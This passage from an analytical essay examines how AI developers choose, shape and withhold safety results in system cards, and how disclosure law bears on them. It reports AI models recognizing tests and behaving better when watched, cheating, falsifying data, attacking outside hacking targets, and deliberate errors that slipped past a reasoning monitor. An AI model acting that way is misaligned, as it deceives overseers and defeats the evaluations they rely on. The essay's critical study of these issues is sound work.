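| | Pass mark sellers choose (1/3) | Most informative pass mark (about 0.58) |
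|---|---|---|
| Sellers with a usable result who pass | 67% | 42% |
| Readers' estimate after a pass | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Readers' estimate after silence | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Reduction in readers' uncertainty (variance) | 33% | 46% |

If sellers published exact scores instead of passes, and still hid scores below 1/3, the reduction would be 56%. But publishing exact scores gains them nothing on average, because they benefit only from being distinguished from sellers who publish nothing. They will prefer a pass/fail test if it is cheaper or more likely to produce a clear result.

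In theory, if two tests cost the same, sellers prefer the more accurate and more reliable one. A seller with private reasons to expect a good result will pick a harder test to stand out, so readers can learn something from a developer's choice of test. An outside certifier with a monopoly sets a higher pass mark than sellers would, but fewer sellers take the test because of its fee.

In a test for dangerous abilities, a model passes as safe when it fails at the task, so very hard tasks make the test easy to pass. If OpenAI had counted only attacks on fully hardened targets, where Irregular saw none succeed, it could have reported that Astra fell short of the Critical level.

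### An experiment on silence

Unraveling depends on readers assuming the worst about silence, and people may be too trusting to do that. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

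Even a minority of trusting readers can stop unraveling. Suppose every developer has tested and everyone knows it. Three quarters of readers draw the right conclusion from silence, while the rest treat a silent developer as average, with a risk of 0.5. The riskiest fifth of developers will then stay quiet. Skeptical readers estimate their average risk at 0.9, but the average estimate across all readers is 0.8, and every developer in that fifth would look worse than that if it published.

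The finding about feedback is discouraging for AI, because readers of a system card rarely learn what a missing result would have shown and have few other cases to learn from. Experts who compare many cards should do better than the participants in a short experiment, and some customers will follow their advice.

Readers can also be too suspicious of undisclosed results. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research showing that the top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. The restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings tend not to disclose them either. One explanation is that a school or restaurant with a strong reputation has little need to prove itself. A developer known for safety might likewise be able to withhold a result without arousing suspicion, whether or not it deserves its reputation.

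### The assumptions applied to frontier AI

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind unraveling. None of them fits frontier AI completely, and several hardly fit at all:

| Assumption | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Quality has one clear dimension | No. Astra resists hidden instructions better than its predecessor, but its reasoning is harder to monitor |
| Sellers know their own quality, and buyers do not | Partly. Developers know more than readers, but their tests leave them uncertain too |
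| Disclosure is free | No. It takes work and can help rivals or attackers |
| Sellers do not react strategically to one another | No. A few close rivals watch one another's releases |
| Buyers will pay something for any improvement | Doubtful where the improvement mainly protects outsiders |
| Buyers all want the same thing | No. A security team may want the hacking ability that alarms a regulator |
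| Buyers draw rational conclusions from silence | Some experts probably do; the experiment suggests that many people do not |
| Buyers know the range of quality on the market | Only roughly, because developers run different tests |

The assumption about sellers' knowledge matters most here, because unraveling also requires readers to know that the seller has a result. Readers know that large developers test for the risks named in their safety frameworks. If OpenAI released a model and said nothing about biology or hacking, few informed readers would believe that it had not tested for those risks. q is close to 1 for results that readers expect developers to have, so developers should publish most of the bad ones. OpenAI did publish Astra's Critical rating and its record virology score, but unraveling may not be the reason, since SB 53 requires a report and some customers want a model with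 those abilities.

Readers don't know which tests a developer ran within each area. For an unusual test, they might reasonably think there is only a 10% chance that the developer tried it. The developer could then hide nearly half of the possible results with almost no harm to its reputation (top row of the table for q). A developer can also exploit this uncertainty by running several versions of a test and publishing only one.

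Even a familiar test can be missing for an innocent reason. Developers retire tests that have become too easy, as OpenAI did for Astra. A reader who notices the gap may not be able to tell whether the developer dropped the test, had technical trouble running it, or disliked the result. A framework that named particular tests in advance would make such gaps easier to see than a general promise to assess biological risk. Outside evaluators that publish under their own names also make it riskier to hide a result, because they may find the same problem.

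The decision whether to test matters more under SB 53 because developers design their own assessments. A developer that fears a bad result may be able to comply by running fewer or easier tests.

Developers have reasons to test that don't depend on how readers judge the published results. A company needs to find faults before its customers do. OpenAI had to know how well Astra could hack in order to protect its own systems, and Anthropic learned from the order against Fable 5 that a jailbreak found by someone else can get a product taken off the market. A duty to publish is unlikely to stop these tests. It is more likely to discourage expensive tests for rare harms to outsiders, such as a long trial of whether a model helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work, because such tests could lead to restrictions and would win few customers even if the results were good.

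The duty could also discourage a developer from following up an alarming result. After Astra's flawed browser test, OpenAI asked for an attack on the official version. A developer that cared only about its published results could instead have stopped and called the evidence inconclusive.

Good results can be awkward to publish too. Dranove and Jin note that cigarette makers avoided the subject of long-term harm, even if their own brand was less harmful than others, because raising it could reduce demand for all cigarettes. A developer with unusually good protection against biological misuse might likewise worry about frightening customers. That worry does not seem to have stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from talking about catastrophic risks in public.

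Smith cites research showing that company managers also issue gloomy forecasts more often than these standard models can explain, and suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming or may fear lawsuits if they delay. An AI developer that expects to publish several system cards a year has a similar reason to build a reputation for candor, because readers who trust it will be less suspicious when a later card leaves out a result.

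But each new result also sets a precedent. According to Dranove and Jin, a seller with a good score may hesitate to publish it for fear of having to publish a worse one later. The same fear could keep a developer from reporting a new kind of test. OpenAI chose to report how badly a monitor did at catching Astra's deliberate errors. If the card for the next model leaves that experiment out, readers who remember it will want to know why.

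## Do developers choose favorable tests and report selectively?

Before publishing a score in a system card, the developer decides which risks to test for, which version of the model to use, how hard to try to bring out an ability, whether to leave the safeguards on, what counts as a pass and which runs to report. Each decision can make a model look safer than it is. The minimum principle predicts that sellers will use this freedom to pick easy tests, but that prediction doesn't show that a particular AI developer has done so.

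To prove that a developer reported selectively, an outsider has to know which results it chose not to show. System cards rarely reveal this. Most of the available evidence is that details are missing, which could also result from haste, secrecy or carelessness.

### Risks, versions and effort

A developer can leave out a whole category of risk. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that Alibaba's report on its Qwen-2 model had a brief test covering crime, fraud, pornography and privacy, none of which is a catastrophic risk. Alibaba may have withheld bad results on weapons, or it may not have tested for them.

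A developer that covers many risks can still choose which result to advertise. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test in which a model faces a very hard or impossible hacking problem and could cheat by attacking something outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute ran a similar test, using simulated hacking challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI included the institute's result in the system card but used the better result to promote the model.

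Some of OpenAI's tests favor its newer model, Astra, because they focus on the weaknesses of older models. For its fixed set of jailbreaks, OpenAI had attacker programs write prompts designed to defeat its past models, then ran those models and Astra on them. It built its everyday safety tests around cases that existing models were handling badly, and its factual tests from conversations in which users had reported errors by earlier models. Suppose two models each fail one prompt in ten, at random. On the prompts that the older model failed, the newer one will succeed nine times out of ten. OpenAI warns that these scores do not represent normal use, and says it expected the older models to do worse on the jailbreaks. Astra also did better against attackers that could adapt to its answers and that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Its resistance to jailbreaks has therefore probably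 improved, but the fixed prompts likely exaggerate how much.

The best-documented case of a developer testing a version of its model that looks better than the released one does not involve safety. In April 2025, Meta's Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and users could not see why. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one it released.

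Developers sometimes run safety tests on a different version from the one they release for more ordinary reasons. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one developer said it had tested an earlier checkpoint (a version saved partway through development) and then confirmed its automated results on the final one. Tests that need people, such as expert attempts to misuse the model, may therefore not have covered the model that customers got. Testing an earlier checkpoint saves time, but it is risky if late training changes the model a lot.

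Effort matters because a test of a dangerous ability measures only what the testers managed to get the model to do. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. For two of those days, it also had fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo thought Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way, because it had so little time and the model so often suspected it was being tested. The test was weak, but OpenAI reported it well by publishing Apollo's opinion alongside the numbers.

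### Chemical and biological tests in three reports

The closest look at how developers report their models' dangerous abilities is *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). It compares the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist published a few months later of what a model report should say about its chemical and biological tests. All three researchers had helped write the checklist. They picked these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, so others were probably worse.

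| Report | Criteria at least partly met | Something it did well | Something it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | Explained clearly how it had changed one standard test | The effect of using an easier format for a virology test |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | Gave a threshold for each test | An example question from a private 33-question test on biological weapons |
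| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Gave margins of error for the virology test | Human experts' scores |

Judged by the best report on each criterion, developers had fully met eight of the 23, partly met another eight, and not met the other seven. No report gave an example question, fully described how the testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities, or specified what result would have changed its conclusion.

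It is convenient for a developer not to say what result would change its conclusion. OpenAI's system card for Astra improves on this by giving expert scores for its main biology tests. But Mowshowitz made much the same complaint about Anthropic's November 2026 biology results.

Gemini's missing expert scores made its results harder to interpret. Google compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version.)

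The o3 report comes closest to an example of favorable test choice. In OpenAI's version of the virology test, the model had to pick one correct answer from several. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no more dangerous. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends asking for every correct answer, which is much harder. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format produced higher scores but showed no difference between the models, perhaps because both had reached the limit of what it could measure.

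This does not show that OpenAI picked the format for that reason. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out. OpenAI disclosed the format, but not how it might affect the comparison.

### Missing context in wider surveys

Two broader studies suggest that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a developer has been selective. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) graded 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025, some written by developers and others by outside testers. Each item scored 2 for a thorough explanation, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for none, and the average was 0.86. Reports scored fairly well on what the testers had examined (1.25), poorly on the access and resources they had (0.35), and worst on how they had been chosen and paid (0.15). Scores varied even within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging between 0.56 and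 1.44.

For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published test results on 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the results, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as how much randomness the model used in choosing its words or how long its answers could be. For 180 combinations of model and test that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings on average and developers supplied none.

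If a developer doesn't publish its test settings, it could try several and report only the best score without anyone noticing. Another organization's result would be a useful check, but for 98.2% of the combinations, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. These figures cover all kinds of tests, most of them unrelated to catastrophic risk. Reuel and colleagues found that independent reporting was more common for safety tests than for general ones.

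### Results with and without safeguards

A model may be safe because it does not know how to do harm or because it refuses to help. Bowen and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI therefore argue that developers should publish test results from both before and after they add safety mitigations. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), their shorter account of the work, reports that OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of the questions correctly on a chemistry test related to weapons. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and o1 with fewer than 15%. The first result alone would have made the models look equally dangerous.

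The reports that Bowen and colleagues reviewed, mostly from 2024, seldom had both kinds of result:

| Developer and model | Pre-mitigation results | Post-mitigation results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, from a "low-refusal" version that it did not define precisely | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, without exact refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One vague sentence, which could refer to either | The same sentence |
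| Alibaba, Qwen-2 | No | A brief test of other harms |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No |

Not all of the omissions make the developer look better. Google left out the alarming half, but Anthropic left out the half that would normally be reassuring, which is hard to explain as an attempt to look safe.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since narrowed the gap. Astra's card includes SecureBio's results with and without filters, and outsiders have tested the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Evidence of a wider change is weaker, because most of the companies that Wan and colleagues studied in late 2025 released their models without publishing any risk tests.

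Even Astra's card has two weaknesses. Bowen and colleagues define a pre-mitigation model as one that never refuses, but the model OpenAI tested often refused. On the questions about laboratory know-how, refusals account for the whole gap between Astra's raw and adjusted scores, so its true score without refusals could be anywhere between the two.

The card also tends to report different tests for models with and without safeguards. OpenAI ran its own jailbreak tests without its production safeguards, while Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards enabled, so readers can't compare the results to find out how much the safeguards help. OpenAI did publish a direct comparison for one test, in which models work with simulated email, sales and project software. It ran that test with and without its default confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user for approval.

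| Runs with an unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
| Any kind, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |
| Unauthorized transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% | 82% |
| Unauthorized transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% | 42% |

Astra is better in every row, but users would see about half the percentage improvement in unauthorized transactions that the model shows without the policy. A developer that wanted to impress could have published only the rows without the policy and still reported accurate numbers.

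### Publishing the best of several scores

Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard on which Maverick did so well, shows visitors two answers from anonymous models and turns their votes into scores. It measures visitors' preferences rather than safety, but it provides the clearest measurements of how much a developer gains by testing several versions in private and publishing one.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tracked the anonymous models on the site from January to March 2025. They identified 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Developers did not have to publish the scores of private versions. (Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and the paper says so.)

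Private testing can raise a score even if the versions are identical. Each copy's score is its true strength plus a random error, because different people vote on different questions. If a developer enters N copies and keeps the best score, then on average:

E[max(score₁, …, score_N)] > true strength, whenever N is at least 2

If the errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of two copies will score about 6 points too high on average, the best of ten about 15, and the best of 27 about 20.

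Singh and colleagues tried this by secretly entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. This is correct, since each margin was about 20 points either way and chance can explain a gap of 17. But a developer that can keep the higher score benefits from chance, so the objection does not answer the criticism.

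The size of the benefit is less certain. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation but describe it inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena says these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks toward zero as new votes come in.

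New votes would remove the effect of luck on a version's score, but not the effect of its real appeal to the people who vote on the site. LMArena sees that as an advantage, arguing that a good leaderboard should help developers find their best model. But the model these voters prefer may not be better at anything else. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from the site, its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits elsewhere. LMArena replied that this test, which uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, is not the leaderboard itself.

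The researchers established that Meta had the opportunity to publish its highest-scoring version, but they did not prove that it did so, because they could not see the private versions' final scores. Their own entries showed how much a developer can gain from such an opportunity.

The leaderboard, now called Arena, has changed some of its rules. Under its policy of April 30, 2026 (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*), an anonymously tested model's score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after release. A developer that wants an early score must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if this is false. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. The April policy let developers choose a public model's standing instructions, but a later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model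 Evaluation*, no longer mentions this. Arena still lets a developer test several private versions of a model and shares the results only with that developer, although Singh and colleagues had asked it to limit the number of versions and publish every score.

The same method would work on a safety test, where it could do more lasting damage. On Arena, further votes gradually correct a lucky score, but a lucky score in a system card stays as published, and nobody outside the company knows how many runs came before it.

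### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A developer can also raise a safety score without doing any safety work, by making its model more capable. Suppose that among past models, every 10-point rise in general ability came with an 8-point rise on a truthfulness test. If a new model gains 10 points in ability and 8 in truthfulness, the truthfulness gain is real, but it is what we would expect from the gain in ability alone. If truthfulness had risen by 12 points, safety work would be a plausible explanation for the extra 4.

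*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' scores on safety tests with their general abilities and the computing power used to train them. Scores on about half of the tests largely tracked general ability. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in general ability as progress in safety.

| Relation to general ability | Kinds of test |
|---|---|
| Strongly rising | Alignment, truthfulness, oversight of more capable systems, resistance to fixed attacks |
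| Weak | Bias, resistance to attackers that adapt, knowing how likely one's answers are to be right |
| Falling | Flattery of users, risk of helping with weapons |

The models in that study are old now, and the pattern may have changed. But it suggests that Astra's gains against adaptive attackers deserve more credit than its gains on fixed prompts, because they are more likely to reflect safety work. An improvement in the last group would be especially impressive, since more capable models tended to do worse there.

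If developers compete on tests where more capable models score higher, their scores will improve with each release whether or not anyone reads them, and publication will seem to have caused the improvement.

### Models that recognize tests

Even a fairly chosen test can mislead if the model realizes it is being tested. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers that it thought this was happening. Such remarks appeared in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Anthropic still judged the model safe, but called the remarks an "urgent sign" that its test scenarios had to become more realistic.

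Apollo's figures for Astra are higher. At the same high reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Suspicions of a test were less common in OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding work, appearing in 9.6% of Astra's runs, but they appeared in only 0.76% of the real conversations behind the simulation. Because several models had written those conversations, OpenAI prefers another comparison. It showed a judge model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect simulation.

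OpenAI's card says that when a model reasons about how it will be graded, the result can be treated much like one from a test the model saw in training. That makes the result much weaker evidence, and the caveat applies to the hacking test behind the 0% in the launch announcement. OpenAI found significantly more of this reasoning in that test than in the coding simulation, though Astra seemed to be reasoning mostly about whether the task was impossible on purpose. The summary at the top of the card now mentions that test recognition limits the evidence on alignment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter page dated the day of the launch, also claims that Astra is better aligned but omits this warning.

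In November 2026, two OpenAI researchers reported that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations from real use, where an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose made a large difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its success rate in opposite directions. The gaps between tests and real use were largest for the models that most often misidentified the purpose. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of hacking skill may ignore a warning that it would follow in real use.

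When a model recognizes a test, the published result can therefore overstate its danger as well as understate it. The UK AI Security Institute could not tell how far Astra's attacks on outside targets depended on its suspicion that the targets were simulated. If Astra attacked only when it correctly suspected a simulation, the 12% would be much weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet.

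A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 points to the more worrying possibility. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior cut cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The model could learn from the line both that it was being tested and what the test measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

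OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on December 3, lists models' ability to recognize tests as one of the problems with fixed tests. The company also monitors models during training and use, and runs audits that look for bad behavior. These checks should be harder for a model to recognize. They are also harder for outsiders to verify, because outsiders can rerun a public test but cannot repeat an analysis of OpenAI's internal traffic.

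### Developers' explanations

Developers have reasonable explanations for some of these gaps, including that testing before release can't find everything in the time available. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed failures the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. The weak tests were apparently an honest mistake. But a shortage of time is a reason to report how long the testers had, as the Astra card does for Apollo. STREAM also asks developers to report how long they had to interpret the results.

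Security is another reason to leave out information. Reed and colleagues accept that sample questions could reveal dangerous information, and that a full description of how to bring out a model's abilities might help attackers or competitors. Publishing a whole test could also let future models train on the answers. They suggest publishing a single redacted question and letting an independent expert see the rest and vouch for it. Security is a much weaker reason for leaving out experts' scores that other researchers have already published.

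The three developers wrote their 2025 reports before STREAM existed, and the lack of an agreed standard is the best defense of those reports. Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time, and they accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of committing to a fixed pass mark. But a developer doesn't need a standard to say how many versions of a test it ran and how it chose the one it published.

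## When do developers delay, shrink or withhold safety reports?

Even a selective report gives outsiders something to question, but developers have also released models weeks before their safety reports, published reports with very little detail, or published none. This was easier before 2026 because no American law required a report. The clearest cases are from 2025.

### Releases without a report

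Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card on April 16. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without any safety information, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. Outside testers then found that Grok 4 would give detailed instructions for making the nerve agents tabun and VX. xAI published a model card in August.

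Google's explanation was weak, since calling a model experimental does not make it less dangerous to the public using it. OpenAI's was better, because a weaker model probably adds little catastrophic risk if the developer already sells a stronger one and has reported on it, though the weaker model may still have faults of its own. OpenAI now reports on smaller releases too. In October 2026 it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, on an update to two existing models, and covered GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to Astra's card.

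Google's practice in 2026 is less clear. On February 12 it released a new version of Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for hard reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its safety framework to run new evaluations after any "material increase in performance". The Midas Project, the watchdog group that later accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, asked Google whether it had published any. Gallagher describes the replies in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay for the group. A Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations applied, and later added that further tests by Google had confirmed its safety.

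The following week, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and published a model card for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this model all along, which would mean people used it for seven days before Google published the card. That delay would be shorter than in 2025, but SB 53, which requires a report by the time a new frontier model is deployed, had by then been in force for six weeks. The inference is reasonable, but only Google knows which model people were using.

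### Short reports and long ones

Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long. Its technical report on Gemini 1.5 was more than 100 pages, but most of that covered the model's capabilities rather than its safety. Google published a fuller account of Gemini 2.5 Pro later in April.

Length is a poor measure of content even within one card. According to its table of contents, OpenAI's card for Astra has 28 pages on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. The section on OpenAI's own use of Astra fits on page 7. Someone worried about what happens inside the company before a launch would learn more from a five-page report on that subject than from the rest of the card.

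Readers can also miss an important admission in a long report. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI wrote that it was activating the associated safeguards. Gallagher found that on page 29, OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards might not appear to meet its framework's standard. The Midas Project also filed a complaint about this. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. Gallagher reports that OpenAI also admits it has no robust way to test for this ability.

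### The risk tiers missing from OpenAI's cards

The Midas Project's September 2026 complaint concerns a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI published in May. It serves as both the safety framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary that the European Code of Practice calls for. The framework names four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. For most of these, OpenAI set out three tiers of increasing danger.

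On September 14, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI had published no tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It had rated GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which does not cover loss of control. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules but requires them to follow those rules.

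The two frameworks overlap, so the omission matters more in some categories than in others:

| Category in the governance framework | Tiers | What Astra's card offers instead |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on computer systems | Three | A Critical rating, based on a definition much like that of Tier 3 |
| CBRN weapons | Three | Biology results compared with the High level |
| Loss of control | Three, which OpenAI calls mostly exploratory | Tests of alignment and monitoring, with no overall level |
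| Harmful manipulation | None yet | No corresponding Preparedness category |

Readers can make a good guess at Astra's tier for hacking but not for loss of control, although some of the evidence is in the card. A model belongs in Tier 2 if it matches a human expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by a monitor that reads its reasoning. It belongs in Tier 3 if it surpasses the best experts and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping human control. In OpenAI's underperformance experiment, a monitor reading Astra's reasoning missed most of the deliberate errors. That result seems to rule out Tier 1 on evasion, and readers would want to know whether OpenAI agrees.

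OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and said the newer governance framework explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI had described the two documents similarly when it published the governance framework.

In its framework, OpenAI says it will use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and promises to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but it does not expressly promise to publish the tiers. The alignment and monitoring results arguably count as such details. However, OpenAI also says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers in each category before accepting the remaining risk. If it did this for Astra, it reached a conclusion and left it out; otherwise, it may have broken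 its promise to assess the risk, which is more important than a promise to publish.

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so OpenAI would owe at most $3 million if a court counted one violation for each release. Gallagher puts the company's value at $730 billion, so the fine would be about $4 for every $1 million of the company's value. Stating the tiers would have cost less than that. The complaint has not visibly changed how OpenAI arranges its reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, again groups dangerous abilities under the Preparedness Framework's headings of biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement.

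California sued OpenAI on November 16, mainly over the July attack on Hugging Face, under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The investigation behind the suit began in September, with a subpoena on September 30.

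The suit has already produced information that OpenAI's reports did not. According to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, and it had publicly disclosed 27. The rest may have been trivial, and SB 53's high bar for reportable incidents may have excluded nearly all of them, but outsiders can't judge because OpenAI has not described them in enough detail. California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's response that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found, and that it has cooperated constructively.

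### Weaker promises

If a company can be fined for breaking its own rules, it has a reason to write rules that are hard to break. OpenAI would have faced no complaint about missing tiers if it had promised in its framework only to "consider" loss of control.

Anthropic supported SB 53. At the time, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to add certain safeguards or pause if a model reached a certain ability, and these were the strictest commitments of any major developer. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. Gallagher notes that this document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The tiers in OpenAI's governance framework also lack binding safeguards and only describe what a model can do, although Forlini says the framework commits the company to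 different safeguards at each tier. OpenAI says elsewhere that it will take "appropriate" measures.

In February 2026 Anthropic also removed its promise to pause from the voluntary policy. It was not alone. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers for the summer 2026 AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified levels of danger. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". (Several of them are prominent critics of the industry, and the institute that publishes the index has long campaigned for tougher action.)

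Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has defended the change by arguing that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a bad finding could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept going. He does not think Anthropic gave in to that pressure. But if a strict promise gives a company a reason to deny that its model is dangerous, the company might report more accurately under a looser one.

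There is a little evidence for this. In August, after dropping the promise, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models. It still released a new model a few weeks later, so admitting the higher risk had little consequence for the company. OpenAI faced greater consequences when it said that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

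A developer that faces no consequence for admitting a danger may report it accurately but do nothing about it, so its reporting would improve without its systems becoming safer.

Outsiders can at least tell when a developer breaks a precise promise, which they can't do with a promise to take "appropriate measures". In August 2025, xAI published a framework in which it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they believe when pressed to lie. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Its later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time.

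### Models that stay inside the company

SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer deploys a new frontier model to others, so a company with an alarming result can avoid publishing it by keeping the model in-house and sending the state a confidential summary. The company may lose sales, but the model is still valuable if it speeds up the company's own research.

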